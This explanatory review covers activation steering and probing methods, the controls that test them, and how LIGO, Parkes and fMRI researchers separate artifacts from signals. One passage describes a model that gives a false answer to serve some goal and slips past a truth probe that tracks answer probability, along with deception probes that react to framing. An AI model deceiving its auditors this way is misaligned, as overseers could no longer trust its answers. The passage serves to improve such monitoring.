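Adding a steering vector 10 units long to a perpendicular activation of the same length turns the activation by 45 degrees and lengthens it to 14.1. If the activation is 100 units long, the same addition turns it by about 6 degrees and barely changes its length.

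In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separated the effects of an activation's direction and length in seven models. They first trained probes for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment on the full activations, on activations rescaled to length one, and on length alone. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes for sentiment in film-review sentences were 92.5% accurate with full activations, 92.4% with rescaled activations and 53.4% with length alone. Across all models and datasets, accuracy with length alone was between 45% and 58%, close to guessing. Direction carries nearly all the information that these probes use, though other properties, such as a model's confidence, could still depend on length.

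Next, they rotated every activation to the same cosine similarity with the steering direction and varied only the activations' length. The table shows the model's perplexity as a multiple of its perplexity without steering.

| Cosine with the steering direction | Length × 0.9 | Length unchanged | Length × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 83.5 |

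The score for the intended behaviour varied by at most 2.5 percentage points across the tested lengths, so length affected text quality much more than it affected the behaviour. The largest differences came at a cosine of 0.7, where even the best setting made perplexity more than 80 times worse, so they matter little for practical steering.

Normalization removes the vector's length from the input to the next block, so a change of length must act through the residual stream itself. When the residual vector is longer, what later layers add changes its direction less. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest instead that a longer vector has more capacity for other information, but they didn't test this directly.

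Their measurements also show that residual-norm units depend on which tokens are averaged. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the standard deviation of activation length was 7% of the mean for the last token of each prompt but 479% across all prompt tokens, largely because of the first token. If 99 tokens have activations of length 20 and one has an activation of length 2,000, the average is about 40, so a push of 20% of the average is 40% of an ordinary token's activation length. Researchers who report strength this way need to say which tokens they averaged. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids the problem by scaling the push to each token's activation length.

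### What each steering control rules out

A steering vector might change behaviour just because it disturbs the model. Raj tested this with three controls at 109 combinations of model, behaviour, layer and strength, all fixed in advance. On held-out questions, CAA vectors shifted the probability of the intended answer, out of two options, by an average of 12.4 percentage points (95% interval 10.5 to 14.4).

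| Control direction | What the control rules out | Average shift, in points | Settings where CAA beat the control's 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, same length | The size of the push alone | 0.1 | 96.3% |
| CAA with shuffled labels | The examples and the method, without the concept | 0.1 | 72.5% |
| Random, same disruption of unrelated outputs | General disturbance of the model | 0.3 | 84.4% |

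To shuffle the labels, Raj swapped the two members of each training pair with probability one half before averaging. For the last control, Raj adjusted the strength of each random direction until it changed the next-token probabilities on 48 unrelated prompts about as much as the CAA vector did. This adjustment matters because two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts.

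Each comparison used only 20 control directions per setting. With so few, another control direction would exceed the estimated 97.5th percentile 5% to 10% of the time, but the results are still far above that percentile.

*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) examined what these controls can miss by steering Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with the user. The study matched all steering directions on how much they disrupted unrelated outputs. Random directions still produced 26.5% of the real vector's effect on average, so some of the apparent benefit came simply from disturbing the model.

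Random directions are also a weak baseline. In a space with thousands of dimensions, they are almost perpendicular to the steering vector, and in this test their cosines with it had a standard deviation of only 0.014. Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 produced 73% of the effect, and those at about 0.5 produced 85%. Outperforming random directions shows that direction matters, but many quite different vectors would also outperform them.

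Shuffled labels have the opposite problem, because a steering vector can fail this control when some of the shuffled vectors are near copies of it. If every training pair differs along exactly the same line, any shuffled average, once rescaled, is either the original vector or its exact opposite. In Luo and colleagues' data, 25.3% of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. Only four of the 320 had a larger effect than the real vector, and all four had cosines above 0.8. Adding more training pairs doesn't necessarily fix this.

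Shuffled vectors can point towards or away from the behaviour, so their effects can average to zero even when each one is large. The last column of Raj's table is therefore more informative. It gives the share of settings in which the CAA vector beat the shuffled-label threshold, which was only 53.1% for Llama 3.1.

None of these controls shows that the vector changed the intended behaviour. For example, a vector that makes a model disagree with everyone will also reduce sycophancy. Luo and colleagues tested for this with pairs of prompts about the same fact, one where the user was wrong and one where the user was right. They steered two models and scored each in two ways. Steering improved the answers to users who were wrong in all four cases, but worsened the answers to users who were right in three of them. When people rated the models' written replies, however, steering made one of the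 two models correct wrong users more often without clearly worsening its replies to users who were right.

*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) uses a stricter control, a vector built by the same method for a rival concept. Both vectors share the general effect of instructing a model to reason about ethics, so comparing them cancels that effect, which a comparison with a random vector can't do.

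### Vectors that track the answer's letter

Researchers often build CAA vectors from multiple-choice questions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which each pair is the same question with two different answer tokens at the end. The resulting vector can contain the difference between the answer tokens as well as the difference between the behaviours. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that contrasting prompts often also differ in length, syntax and task framing.

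Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested whether such vectors track meaning or answer letters. They used descriptions of behaviour that people had labelled taboo, normal or expected, and built the vectors with A meaning taboo, B normal and C expected. Then they changed what the letters meant without changing the vectors. The table shows how far steering shifted the model's preference, measured in log-likelihood after subtracting the effect of random vectors.

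| Meaning of A, B and C in the test | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The original format can't distinguish the two explanations. In the last two rows, where no letter kept its meaning, the vectors pushed slightly away from the intended answer.

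Gao and colleagues found that the directions that most affected the model's choice between letters held 15.4% of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect. The letter effect fell by 98.3% when they built the vector from activations recorded before the model had read the answer options.

The vectors don't always track letters more than meaning. In a larger test that also changed the symbols and the order of the options, Qwen2.5-7B tracked meaning more than letters, unlike the other three models. On a dataset of good, acceptable and bad actions, the vectors tracked meaning under every relabelling. This difference from the main test could come from the layer as well as the dataset. The test on good, acceptable and bad actions steered at middle layers, while the main test steered at about 75% depth, and the letter effect in the main dataset was much weaker at 50% depth.

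Multiple-choice results can also fail to predict what a model writes. Gao and colleagues tested published CAA vectors for refusal and sycophancy on two Llama 2 models. The refusal vector strongly increased the refusing option's score but didn't increase refusals in free text (−0.13 on the judges' scale, 95% interval −0.54 to +0.18). The sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score for sycophancy but made written answers more sycophantic. Raj likewise found that steering towards refusal didn't increase refusal in written answers, although steering away from refusal reduced it.

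### Directions that track the answer's probability

A capable model usually assigns the highest probability to the correct answer, so a probe trained to recognize correctness may learn probability instead. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*. They defined an answer's probability as the total probability of every text that leads to it, and in most experiments estimated this total from the model's scores for a fixed list of options.

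Probes trained on questions where the model favoured the correct answer chose correct answers on new questions more often than a baseline that picks the answer with the highest average log-probability per token. Probes trained on questions where the model favoured a wrong answer did worse than that baseline on the same new questions, in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The training labels marked the correct answer in both cases.

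Yu and colleagues also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, with the more probable one as the target. In Qwen2.5-7B, these probes still chose the correct answer to 78.0% of science questions. Probes trained on pairs with large probability gaps, which could include correct answers, scored 79.4%, and the baseline scored 50.0%.

Yu and colleagues built a steering vector in Gemma-3-4B by subtracting activations for wrong answers from those for correct ones. On questions about social bias and safety, adding the vector favoured whichever answer the model already preferred, even when that answer was wrong.

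For factual questions, picking up probability instead of correctness isn't entirely a failure, because even a perfect probe of a mistaken model's beliefs would point to the wrong answer. These methods picked up probability when the two conflicted, but the model may still represent correctness separately. The steering result comes from one small model choosing between fixed options.

The problem is more serious for safety, because a model may represent an answer as harmful or false and still assign it the highest probability. If a model gives a false answer to serve some goal, a truth probe that tracks probability would score that answer as true, and an auditor relying on the probe would miss the falsehood.

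Deception probes can also respond to the instructions or framing around a statement. *Position* (2026) tested existing probes on sarcasm, role-play, games that asked for wrong answers, and deceptive lines that the model had only to repeat or translate. The probes often flagged deception, although none of these prompts called for real deception. In a control experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes could identify which instruction a model had received even when the inserted response gave no answer and so couldn't be a lie. High accuracy at separating honest from deceptive instructions therefore isn't evidence that a probe detects lying.

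*The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends varying which symbol stands for which answer and training truth probes on both honest and deceptive examples. In honest examples, the model normally gives the true answer, so a probe trained only on those cannot learn to distinguish the true answer from the model's answer.

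## How do physicists tell an instrument effect from a signal?

In many probing and steering experiments, two causes, such as an answer's meaning and the letter that labels it, can produce the same reading. Physicists have the same problem. A passing truck and a distant collision of black holes can both move a mirror in a gravitational-wave detector, and a microwave oven can produce a radio burst that seems to come from deep space.

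LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, has two detectors in the United States, at Hanford in Washington State and Livingston in Louisiana. Each uses laser light to compare the lengths of two perpendicular 4-kilometre arms. A gravitational wave changes the difference between the two lengths, and physicists look for signals in the strain:

h = ΔL / L

Here ΔL is the change in that difference and L is the normal length of an arm. At a strain of 10⁻²¹, ΔL is 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, about 1/400 the width of a proton, so very small disturbances can hide a signal or look like one.

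### Glitches and witnesses

Glitches are short bursts of noise in a detector's strain data. In *LIGO Detector Characterization in the Second and Third Parts*, Glanzer, Helmling-Cornell and colleagues (2026) studied noise from the part of LIGO's fourth observing run between April 2024 and November 2025. They attribute most of the low-frequency glitches at the Livingston detector to laser light that scattered off vibrating surfaces.

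Each detector records the strain and thousands of auxiliary channels, which monitor ground motion, sound, magnetic fields, temperature and the detector's own lasers and controls. If a ground sensor and the strain jump at the same moment, the jump in the strain probably has a local cause. Physicists call such a sensor a witness and can use it to build a veto, a rule that discards data from times when the witness shows a disturbance.

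A veto also discards any real signal at those times, so searches for merging black holes and neutron stars now mostly avoid vetoes based on auxiliary channels. One search compares the strain with templates, which are predicted waveforms, and uses auxiliary channels to flag times that may contain a glitch. In two weeks of data from Hanford, the flagged times made up 0.08% of the total but contained nearly 14% of the matches to the shortest templates, which look most like glitches. The search lowers the rank of short candidates at flagged times but barely changes the rank of longer ones.

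In *GW070605*, Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026) also used few vetoes when they re-analysed LIGO data from 2005 to 2010. Their search program learns from the data what noise looks like, and similar programs had worked better without vetoes. The researchers suspect that vetoes remove the most obvious glitches, which the program needs as examples of noise.

Some glitches have no known counterpart in the detector's auxiliary sensors. One type, the blip glitch, appeared 0.84 times an hour at Hanford in the last part of the fourth observing run, about half its rate in the third.

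### Safety injections

A witness is only useful if it doesn't respond to gravitational waves. For example, LIGO's control systems push on the mirrors to hold them in position, so a channel that records this push might also respond when a gravitational wave arrives. LIGO physicists call such a channel unsafe, because a veto based on it could discard a real event.

They don't know how the strain affects each of the thousands of channels, so they test the channels with safety injections:

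1. They push on a mirror at the end of an arm with a photon calibrator, a laser whose light exerts a known pressure. The push is a short oscillation that grows and then fades.
2. The push changes the length of the arm, so a known signal appears in the strain.
3. They check about 5,000 auxiliary channels for activity at the times of the injections.
4. They classify any channel that responds as unsafe and bar it from vetoes.

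With 5,000 channels, some will have a glitch at the right moment by chance. If a channel's glitches arrive at random at an average rate of λ, the probability that at least one falls within a time t before or after an injection is

p = 1 − e^(−2λt)

Suppose each channel has ten glitches an hour, and a glitch within a tenth of a second of an injection counts as a response. Then the probability p that a channel appears to respond to a single injection by chance is about 0.056%, so about three of the 5,000 channels will appear to respond. The probability that a channel appears to respond to three injections in a row is p³, or about 2 in 10 billion, so repeating the injection removes almost all false matches.

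*A Coincidence Null Test for Poisson-Distributed Events* (2020) develops this idea into a statistical test. Real glitches don't arrive perfectly at random, so the test also compares each set of three injections with sets of three randomly chosen times without injections.

Few channels turn out to be unsafe. At Virgo, a similar detector in Italy, *Virgo Detector Characterization and Data Quality during the O3 run* (2022) reports 69 unsafe channels out of about 2,500. Glanzer and colleagues saw no significant changes when they repeated the test at LIGO during the second part of the fourth run. A channel that passes could still respond to signals stronger than the injected ones or at a different frequency.

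### Agreement between detectors

A gravitational wave reaches the two LIGO detectors within about 10 milliseconds of each other, the time light takes to travel between them, while a truck near the detector at Livingston can't disturb the one at Hanford. *GWTC-5.0* (2026), which describes the methods behind a catalogue of gravitational-wave signals, includes several searches that use this fact. One looks for matches to the same template in both detectors, separated by no more than the light-travel time plus 5 milliseconds.

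Unrelated glitches in different detectors sometimes line up by chance. Physicists estimate how often this happens by shifting one detector's data in time by much more than 10 milliseconds and repeating the search. After the shift, a real signal no longer lines up across detectors, so the remaining matches are due to chance. Ten days of data with 1,000 different shifts give about 27 years of background, and one search in *GWTC-5.0* used about 1,000 years. A candidate's false-alarm rate is how often noise alone would produce an event that ranks at least as high.

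Abac, Abouelfettouh and colleagues (2025), in *All-sky search for short gravitational-wave bursts*, set their threshold at one false alarm per 100 years. In eight months of data, noise would have less than a 1% chance of passing that threshold in any one analysis, but they ran four, so the overall chance could be up to four times as high. The false-alarm rates in *GWTC-5.0* also don't correct for the use of several searches.

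A false-alarm rate is also different from the probability that a candidate is false, which depends on how common real signals are:

p(real) = A / (A + N)

Here A is the rate at which real signals produce candidates of a given rank, and N is the rate at which noise does. If real signals produce three such candidates a year and noise produces one, a candidate has a 75% chance of being real. These estimates can be wrong too. *GWTC-5.0* reports a correction to one search that raised the odds by a factor of about 3.6, enough to move a candidate from 50% to 78%.

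Agreement between detectors is good evidence only if their noise is independent. Fong and colleagues left out a second, less sensitive detector at Hanford because it shared a vacuum system with the first. Even the noise at Hanford and Livingston is correlated at some frequencies, including near 60 hertz, the frequency of the US power supply. A brief disturbance that reached both sites at once would be harder to catch. Shifting one site's data in time would misalign the two recordings of the disturbance, just as it does for a real signal, so the background estimate would not include it.

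A very low false-alarm rate can't rule out causes that the background estimate leaves out. In data from June 2007, Fong and colleagues found an apparent merger of two neutron stars and estimated that noise would produce a candidate that strong less than once in a billion years. They later found a matching signal in the channel that drives one of the mirrors. The signal was a test that LIGO staff had injected, and it was missing from the public list of injections. Fong and colleagues had checked LIGO's internal records for unlisted injections before they began.

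### From correlation to cause

Automated checks run on each candidate within minutes, staff on duty look at any candidate with a warning, and volunteers later re-examine all of them. In the second part of the fourth run, LIGO and its partners issued 114 public alerts and retracted nine. Most of the retractions came from concerns about the search programs, but scattered light contributed to three and vibrations recorded by accelerometers contributed to another. For 25 of the remaining candidates, the team had to subtract a glitch from the data.

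Physicists often have to change the setup to find the source of persistent noise. Hanford's data contained a series of noise peaks spaced about 30 hertz apart. Magnetometer readings suggested that the source was video cameras near the laser, and the peaks disappeared when staff switched the cameras off. A second series, spaced about 100 hertz apart, remained, although the team had thought the two series were related.

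Correlation was less helpful at Livingston, where the detector's sensitivity rose and fell about every 30 minutes. A regression picked out many channels at one end of the detector, because temperature, humidity and several electronic signals all followed the same cycle. One possible cause was an electronic signal in a system that stabilizes the arm length. Glanzer and colleagues unlocked the control loops connected to it, but the cycle continued.

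Interventions can also mislead if they are too strong. When Glanzer and colleagues shook a platform at Livingston, they produced scattered-light noise almost 100 times larger than the noise in normal operation. This shows that parts on the platform can scatter light, but it's weaker evidence that they caused the ordinary noise. The same doubt applies to a steering vector that pushes activations far outside their normal range.

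### The microwave ovens at Parkes

In 2007, astronomers reported the first fast radio burst, FRB 010724, in old data from the Parkes radio telescope in Australia. Its high frequencies arrived before its low ones. Electrons in space produce this pattern by delaying radio waves in proportion to 1/frequency². The size of the delay gives the dispersion measure, which indicates how much material the wave has crossed. FRB 010724 had a dispersion measure of 375 parsecs per cubic centimetre, high enough to suggest a source far outside our galaxy.

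Parkes also picked up bursts called perytons, which had a similar sweep and often a dispersion measure near 400. If perytons came from Earth, perhaps the first fast radio burst did too. In *Identifying the source of perytons at the Parkes radio telescope*, Petroff, Keane and colleagues (2015) started from the fact that all 25 perytons in earlier papers had occurred during office hours, mostly on weekdays. They also knew that perytons appeared in all 13 of the telescope's beams, which point at different patches of sky, while a distant source normally appears in only one or a few.

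In December 2014, the observatory installed a monitor that covered a much wider range of frequencies than the telescope's receiver. Three perytons arrived in one week the following month, and each time the monitor detected emission between 2.3 and 2.5 gigahertz, a range that microwave ovens use. A similar monitor 400 kilometres away detected emission during only one of the three, so the source was probably local. But the Parkes monitor had also detected such emission hundreds of times without a peryton, so a running oven alone couldn't explain the perytons.

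Petroff and colleagues then tried to make perytons. In February 2015, they heated mugs of water in three ovens and detected one peryton, apparently from an oven in a well-shielded tower. They later learned that someone had been using the staff kitchen's oven at the time. In a second test, they pointed the telescope in directions where perytons were common, but none appeared. In March, they stopped the kitchen oven mid-cycle by opening its door, and detected three bright perytons at the exact moments it opened.

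The failed test used the right ovens but let them finish normally. So when researchers don't yet know which conditions matter, failing to reproduce an artifact is weak evidence against an explanation.

The ovens also accounted for details that Petroff and colleagues hadn't set out to reproduce. The kitchen oven gave dispersion measures of about 400 and one in the visitors' centre gave about 200, matching the two groups in the older data. Almost all the perytons with high values had occurred when the kitchen oven had a clear line of sight to the receiver. However, opening the oven door produced a peryton only about half the time, and they couldn't explain how the oven produced the frequency sweep.

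They then checked whether an oven could have caused FRB 010724. The telescope's dish blocked the line of sight from the kitchen. The visitors' centre was in view, but its oven produced the wrong dispersion measure, and the burst arrived at 5:50 in the morning, when the centre was closed. The burst was also bright in only three beams. Unlike perytons, other fast radio bursts occurred throughout the day and followed the 1/frequency² rule precisely.

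The ovens caused the perytons but not the burst, so researchers would have rejected a real discovery if they had dismissed every signal that looked like a peryton.

### Blind injections and blind analysis

In September 2010, the LIGO and Virgo searches found a strong candidate that physicists nicknamed the Big Dog because it seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) explains that a small group had permission to secretly inject fake signals by moving the detectors' mirrors. The analysts therefore had to treat the candidate as possibly real. According to *Parameter estimation for compact binary coalescence signals* (2013), they learned it was an injection only after completing the search.

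A blind injection tests people's decisions as well as the software. If analysts knew that a signal was fake, they might check it less carefully. If they knew there were no injections, they might dismiss a surprising signal as another glitch.

*Gravitational Waves* (2012) describes two problems that the exercise revealed. First, in the time-shifted data, the Hanford part of the fake signal formed strong chance matches with noise from Livingston. When physicists excluded that part, no background event ranked as high as the candidate, so they couldn't estimate its false-alarm rate accurately. Second, slightly outdated software had introduced artifacts into the planted signal, which made some of the source's measured properties puzzling.

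An earlier blind injection accidentally tested a veto. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) reports that the fake signal arrived during strong ground motion at Livingston, and a veto removed it from the main list of candidates. The organizers revealed the injection before the analysts had checked what the veto had removed, so nobody knows whether the analysts would have found it.

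Blind analysis addresses a different bias by hiding the result from the analysts until they have settled their methods. Suppose a team expects a measurement of 10 and gets 12. They look for mistakes, correct two of them, reach 10 and stop. Both corrections may be right, but the team would have kept looking if the result were still 12, so it is more likely to miss mistakes that push the result towards 10. To prevent this, a colleague can add a secret number to the result and reveal the number only when the analysis is complete. Physicists who look for rare events can instead hide the part of the data where the signal would appear.

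LIGO has also used held-out data for a similar purpose. Fong and colleagues note that earlier analysts set aside about 10% of the data from 2009 and 2010 to tune their search and study noise, and didn't search that part for signals.

### A real signal from the wrong source

Neither kind of blinding helps if everyone has the wrong explanation for a real signal. In March 2014, the BICEP2 team announced that its telescope at the South Pole had detected a swirling pattern in the polarization of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Gravitational waves from the universe's first moments could produce this pattern. The team had compared maps from different parts of its data to rule out instrument errors, and the pattern was real.

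But dust in our own galaxy can produce the same pattern, and BICEP2 had observed at only one frequency, 150 gigahertz. More observations at that frequency would have measured the pattern more precisely without revealing its source.

The Planck satellite had measured polarization at several frequencies, including 353 gigahertz. In the units that astronomers use for these maps, the background radiation looks equally strong at both frequencies, while dust is about 25 times stronger at the higher one. If c is the contribution of the background and d is the contribution of dust at 150 gigahertz, then

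signal at 150 GHz = c + d

signal at 353 GHz = c + 25d

For example, readings of 5 and 101 would give d = 4 and c = 1, so dust would account for four-fifths of the signal at 150 gigahertz. In 2015, the two teams published a joint analysis that found clear evidence of dust and no significant evidence of gravitational waves from the early universe.

This kind of test works whenever two explanations predict different results under a new condition. For example, changing what the answer letters A, B and C stood for separated the effect of the letters from the effect of their meanings.

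### What carries over to language models

Language model researchers can record witnesses too. For a deception probe, these might include prompt length, token position, the norm of the activation vector and the probability the model assigns to its answer. If prompt length predicts the probe's score as well as deception does, the probe may be detecting prompt length.

A witness for a language model can also be unsafe. For example, the probability of an answer is an unsafe witness for a truth probe, because true answers are usually more probable. A researcher who rejected every direction that correlated with probability might reject a real truth direction. It's better to test the probe on questions where the most probable answer is false.

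Filters also need to be checked, because they can remove part of the signal researchers are looking for. In interpretability, this could happen when researchers drop the first token, remove the first principal component or discard unusually long vectors. They can test a filter by planting a known signal and checking whether it survives, as LIGO does with its safety injections.

Interpretability researchers can also produce many artifacts on demand, for example by adding a BOS token or padding honest prompts to the length of deceptive ones. As at Parkes, they then need to check whether the artifact explains the finding. If padding raises a probe's score slightly, prompt length affects the score, but a much larger difference between honest and deceptive prompts may still be real.

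Blinding is also practical in interpretability research. One researcher can mix real steering vectors with random ones and hide which are which from the people who judge the model's answers. People who name SAE features could likewise receive texts that activate a real feature mixed with texts chosen at random, without being told which are which.

### What doesn't carry over

A language model has no independent second detector. A second copy of the same weights repeats the same artifacts, and two SAEs trained on one model's activations can share artifacts, just as the two Hanford detectors could pick up the same noise through their shared vacuum system. A separately trained model is more independent, but it may lack a real mechanism that the first model has. Many models also share a design that produces attention sinks, so a pattern that appears in all of them can still be an artifact.

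The closest equivalent of a time shift is shuffling a probe's labels, which keeps the activations unchanged but breaks their connection to the property of interest. Shuffling has the same limitation as time shifts. If all the deceptive prompts are longer than the honest ones, shuffling the labels breaks their connection to both length and deception. The real probe will outperform probes trained on shuffled labels even if it detects only length.

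Artifacts in a language model are also often part of what researchers are studying. LIGO's staff could switch off the cameras at Hanford without changing the black holes they wanted to observe, but zeroing massive activations or removing LayerNorm changes the model. Removing an artifact only from the recorded activations leaves the model unchanged, but can still discard information that the model uses.

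Researchers with access to a language model's weights can record every activation, and they can rerun a prompt as often as they like, changing one token and holding everything else fixed. LIGO, by contrast, can't observe the same merger twice, and its sensors don't show what causes a blip glitch. Recording so many activations also produces many chance matches, just as a single safety injection would among 5,000 channels, but researchers can easily test those matches on new prompts.

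## How does neuroimaging remove artifacts, and when does the removal create new ones?

Neuroimaging resembles interpretability more than gravitational-wave physics does. Its researchers record many thousands of signals at once from a system they only partly understand, and many of their artifacts come from the brain and body they are studying. They have spent decades learning to remove those artifacts, but some of their methods create new ones.

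Functional MRI divides the brain into voxels, small cubes often a few millimetres wide, and tracks blood oxygen in each one. Science News' *Trawling the brain* cites an estimate of 5.5 million neurons per voxel. Because blood oxygen is only an indirect sign of neural activity, heartbeat and breathing also affect the signal. Breathing does this partly by changing carbon dioxide levels in the blood, which widens or narrows the vessels. Head motion affects the signal too, because each voxel is a fixed position in the scanner. *Considerations for MRI study design and implementation in pediatric and clinical populations* explains that if the head shifts by half a voxel, the voxel mixes signals from two parts of the brain.

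### A dead salmon and 130,000 voxels

Some artifacts have no physical cause. The neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to identify their emotions. The scan had about 130,000 voxels, according to Scientific American's *Lessons from a Dead Fish*. A cluster of voxels in the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the pictures. When the team corrected for the number of tests, no active regions remained.

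*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes an uncorrected threshold of p = 0.001 as common in early studies. At that threshold, 130,000 voxels with no signal produce about 130 false positives on average. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of any false positive below 5% across these voxels requires a threshold of about p = 0.0000004 for each one.

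The salmon is evidence only against uncorrected fMRI studies, but those were common. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a review of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012 in which 41% reported no formal correction. Strict correction also hides weak effects that are real, so some neuroscientists argued for milder methods.

Science News describes a similar test in living people. A study found 13 brain regions where men and women differed during a language task. The researchers then mixed the men and women at random into two new groups and found 14 regions that differed.

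### Clusters that are too large

Because single voxels rarely pass a strict correction, most researchers test groups of neighbouring voxels instead. This method, cluster inference, has four steps:

1. Choose a threshold, such as p = 0.01, and keep every voxel that passes it.
2. Join neighbouring voxels that passed into clusters.
3. Calculate the cluster size that noise alone would exceed in only 5% of analyses.
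4. Report the clusters larger than that.

The third step requires a model of the noise. Nearby voxels have similar noise, so clusters also form by chance, and these clusters are larger when the similarity extends over longer distances. The standard software assumed that similarity falls with distance along a Gaussian curve and that the noise is equally smooth everywhere in the brain.

In 2016, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson tested these assumptions on scans of 499 healthy people at rest. They analysed the scans as if the people had been doing tasks, so any apparent response to a task was false. Their abstract, quoted in Gelman's *fMRI clusterf* (2016), reports 3 million group analyses and false-positive rates of up to 70%, when the target was 5%. Both assumptions were wrong, because noise stayed similar over longer distances than a Gaussian curve allows and its smoothness varied across the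 brain. Nichols writes in *Errata for Cluster failure* (NISOx blog, 2016) that a threshold of 0.01 gave error rates of 50% or more in the worst-affected method. A threshold of 0.001 was much better, but the rate was still almost always above 5%.

The 70% figure is the chance that an analysis contains at least one false cluster. Discover's *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (2016) points out that this differs from the share of findings that are false. Suppose 100 studies each find nine real clusters, and 70 of them also find one false cluster. Then 70 of the 970 clusters, about 7%, are false.

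The paper also overstated how many studies were affected. It said the results cast doubt on some 40,000 studies, roughly the entire fMRI literature, and the researchers later changed this to "a number of fMRI studies". Nichols roughly estimated that 3,500 papers had used cluster inference with a threshold of 0.01 or looser, while about 13,000 had used no correction for multiple comparisons at all, which was the problem the salmon scan had demonstrated.

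*Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* also objects that cluster inference fails only with a low threshold and that this was already well known. Other critics thought the pretend tasks were unrealistic, or that giving everyone the same task timing could pick up a response the participants really shared. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, tried two alternating pretend tasks, with and without a different random timing for each person, and the false-positive rates did not fall.

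A permutation test avoids assumptions about smoothness by shuffling the data to measure how large a cluster can arise by chance. It kept false positives near 5% when Eklund and colleagues compared two groups, but not always when they tested a single group's average response. The worst results came from scans made in Oulu, Finland. The researchers concluded that physiological artifacts had left similar patterns in different people, so data meant to contain no effect had a real shared signal. The rate reached 5% only after they trained a noise-removal program on examples from Oulu and tested for both increases and decreases. A method can therefore look faulty because a supposedly null dataset contains an unintended effect.

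### Choosing and scoring on the same noise

Correcting for the number of tests doesn't prevent circular analysis, which is using the same data to choose voxels and to measure the effect in them. Suppose researchers scan 20 people and compare activity in 10,000 voxels with an anxiety score. Each voxel contains only independent noise, unrelated to anxiety.

About 10 voxels will pass a one-sided threshold of 0.001, which with 20 people requires a correlation of at least 0.65. The average correlation in those voxels will be about 0.69. If the researchers average the 10 voxels into one "anxiety region", much of the remaining noise cancels and the correlation rises to about 0.95. In 20 new people, the same region will have a correlation of zero, give or take 0.23. (Real voxels share noise with their neighbours, so averaging would raise the correlation less.)

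Such errors were common in published work. Science News reports that Kriegeskorte and colleagues found some form of them in 42% of the fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. Vul and colleagues found them in 28 of the 53 papers they examined. Their article, first titled "Voodoo correlations in social neuroscience", appeared in the same year as the Kriegeskorte review.

Some neuroscientists replied that many of the criticized studies had run only one test, a corrected search for voxels related to a trait. The correlations these studies then reported described the voxels found and weren't a second test. If the correction was adequate, this is a good defence of the claim that an effect exists, but not of the effect's reported size. In the example, a voxel with a true correlation of 0.3 could pass the threshold only if its measured correlation was at least 0.65. A fair estimate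 of the size requires choosing voxels with one set of data and measuring the correlation in separate data.

### Head motion that looks like connectivity

Many fMRI studies measure functional connectivity, usually while people rest. Functional connectivity is the correlation over time between the signals from two brain regions. Head motion changes the signals in many voxels at once, so it can create correlations. In early 2012, three teams, including one led by Jonathan Power, reported that movements of less than a millimetre strengthened the apparent connections between nearby regions and weakened those between distant ones.

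Van Dijk, Sabuncu and Buckner (2012), another of the three teams, sorted people into ten groups by how much they moved. Connectivity differed between the groups, and motion was the only other major difference the researchers knew of. This is a serious problem for studies of children, who move more than adults. According to *Removing motion and physiological artifacts from intrinsic BOLD fluctuations*, researchers now attribute one earlier finding about brain maturation to motion.

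Studies of illness have the same problem. In *Using Dual Regression to Investigate Network Shape and Amplitude*, a difference between people with schizophrenia and healthy people disappeared when the researchers set a strict limit on motion. The limit also cut the sample from 26 people to 18, which may explain part of the change.

Researchers use three main types of correction:

- **Motion regressors.** Software estimates the head's three shifts and three rotations in each frame of the scan. A regression then finds the part of each voxel's signal that follows these six numbers and subtracts it.
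- **Censoring.** Researchers drop or replace the frames in which the head moved too much.
- **Component-based denoising.** Software splits the recording into patterns and removes those that look like noise, for example because they follow head motion or come from the fluid around the brain.

In *Benchmarking confound regression strategies for the control of motion artifact*, Ciric, Wolf and colleagues (2016) compared 12 methods on 193 young adults who had all kept fairly still. They counted the connections whose strength still depended on how much each person had moved.

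| Method | Connections still related to motion |
|---|---|
| 6 motion regressors | 82% |
| 24 motion regressors | 79% |
| Components from the most variable voxels | 48% |
| Average signals from white matter and fluid | 33% |
| Automatic removal of motion components (ICA-AROMA) | 12% |
| Components from white matter and fluid, plus motion regressors | 5% |
| 6 motion regressors, plus white matter, fluid and whole-brain signals | 4% |
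| 36 regressors plus censoring | Under 1% |

Two average signals removed motion artifacts better than 24 numbers describing the motion itself. So measuring a disturbance precisely doesn't always show how it affects the data.

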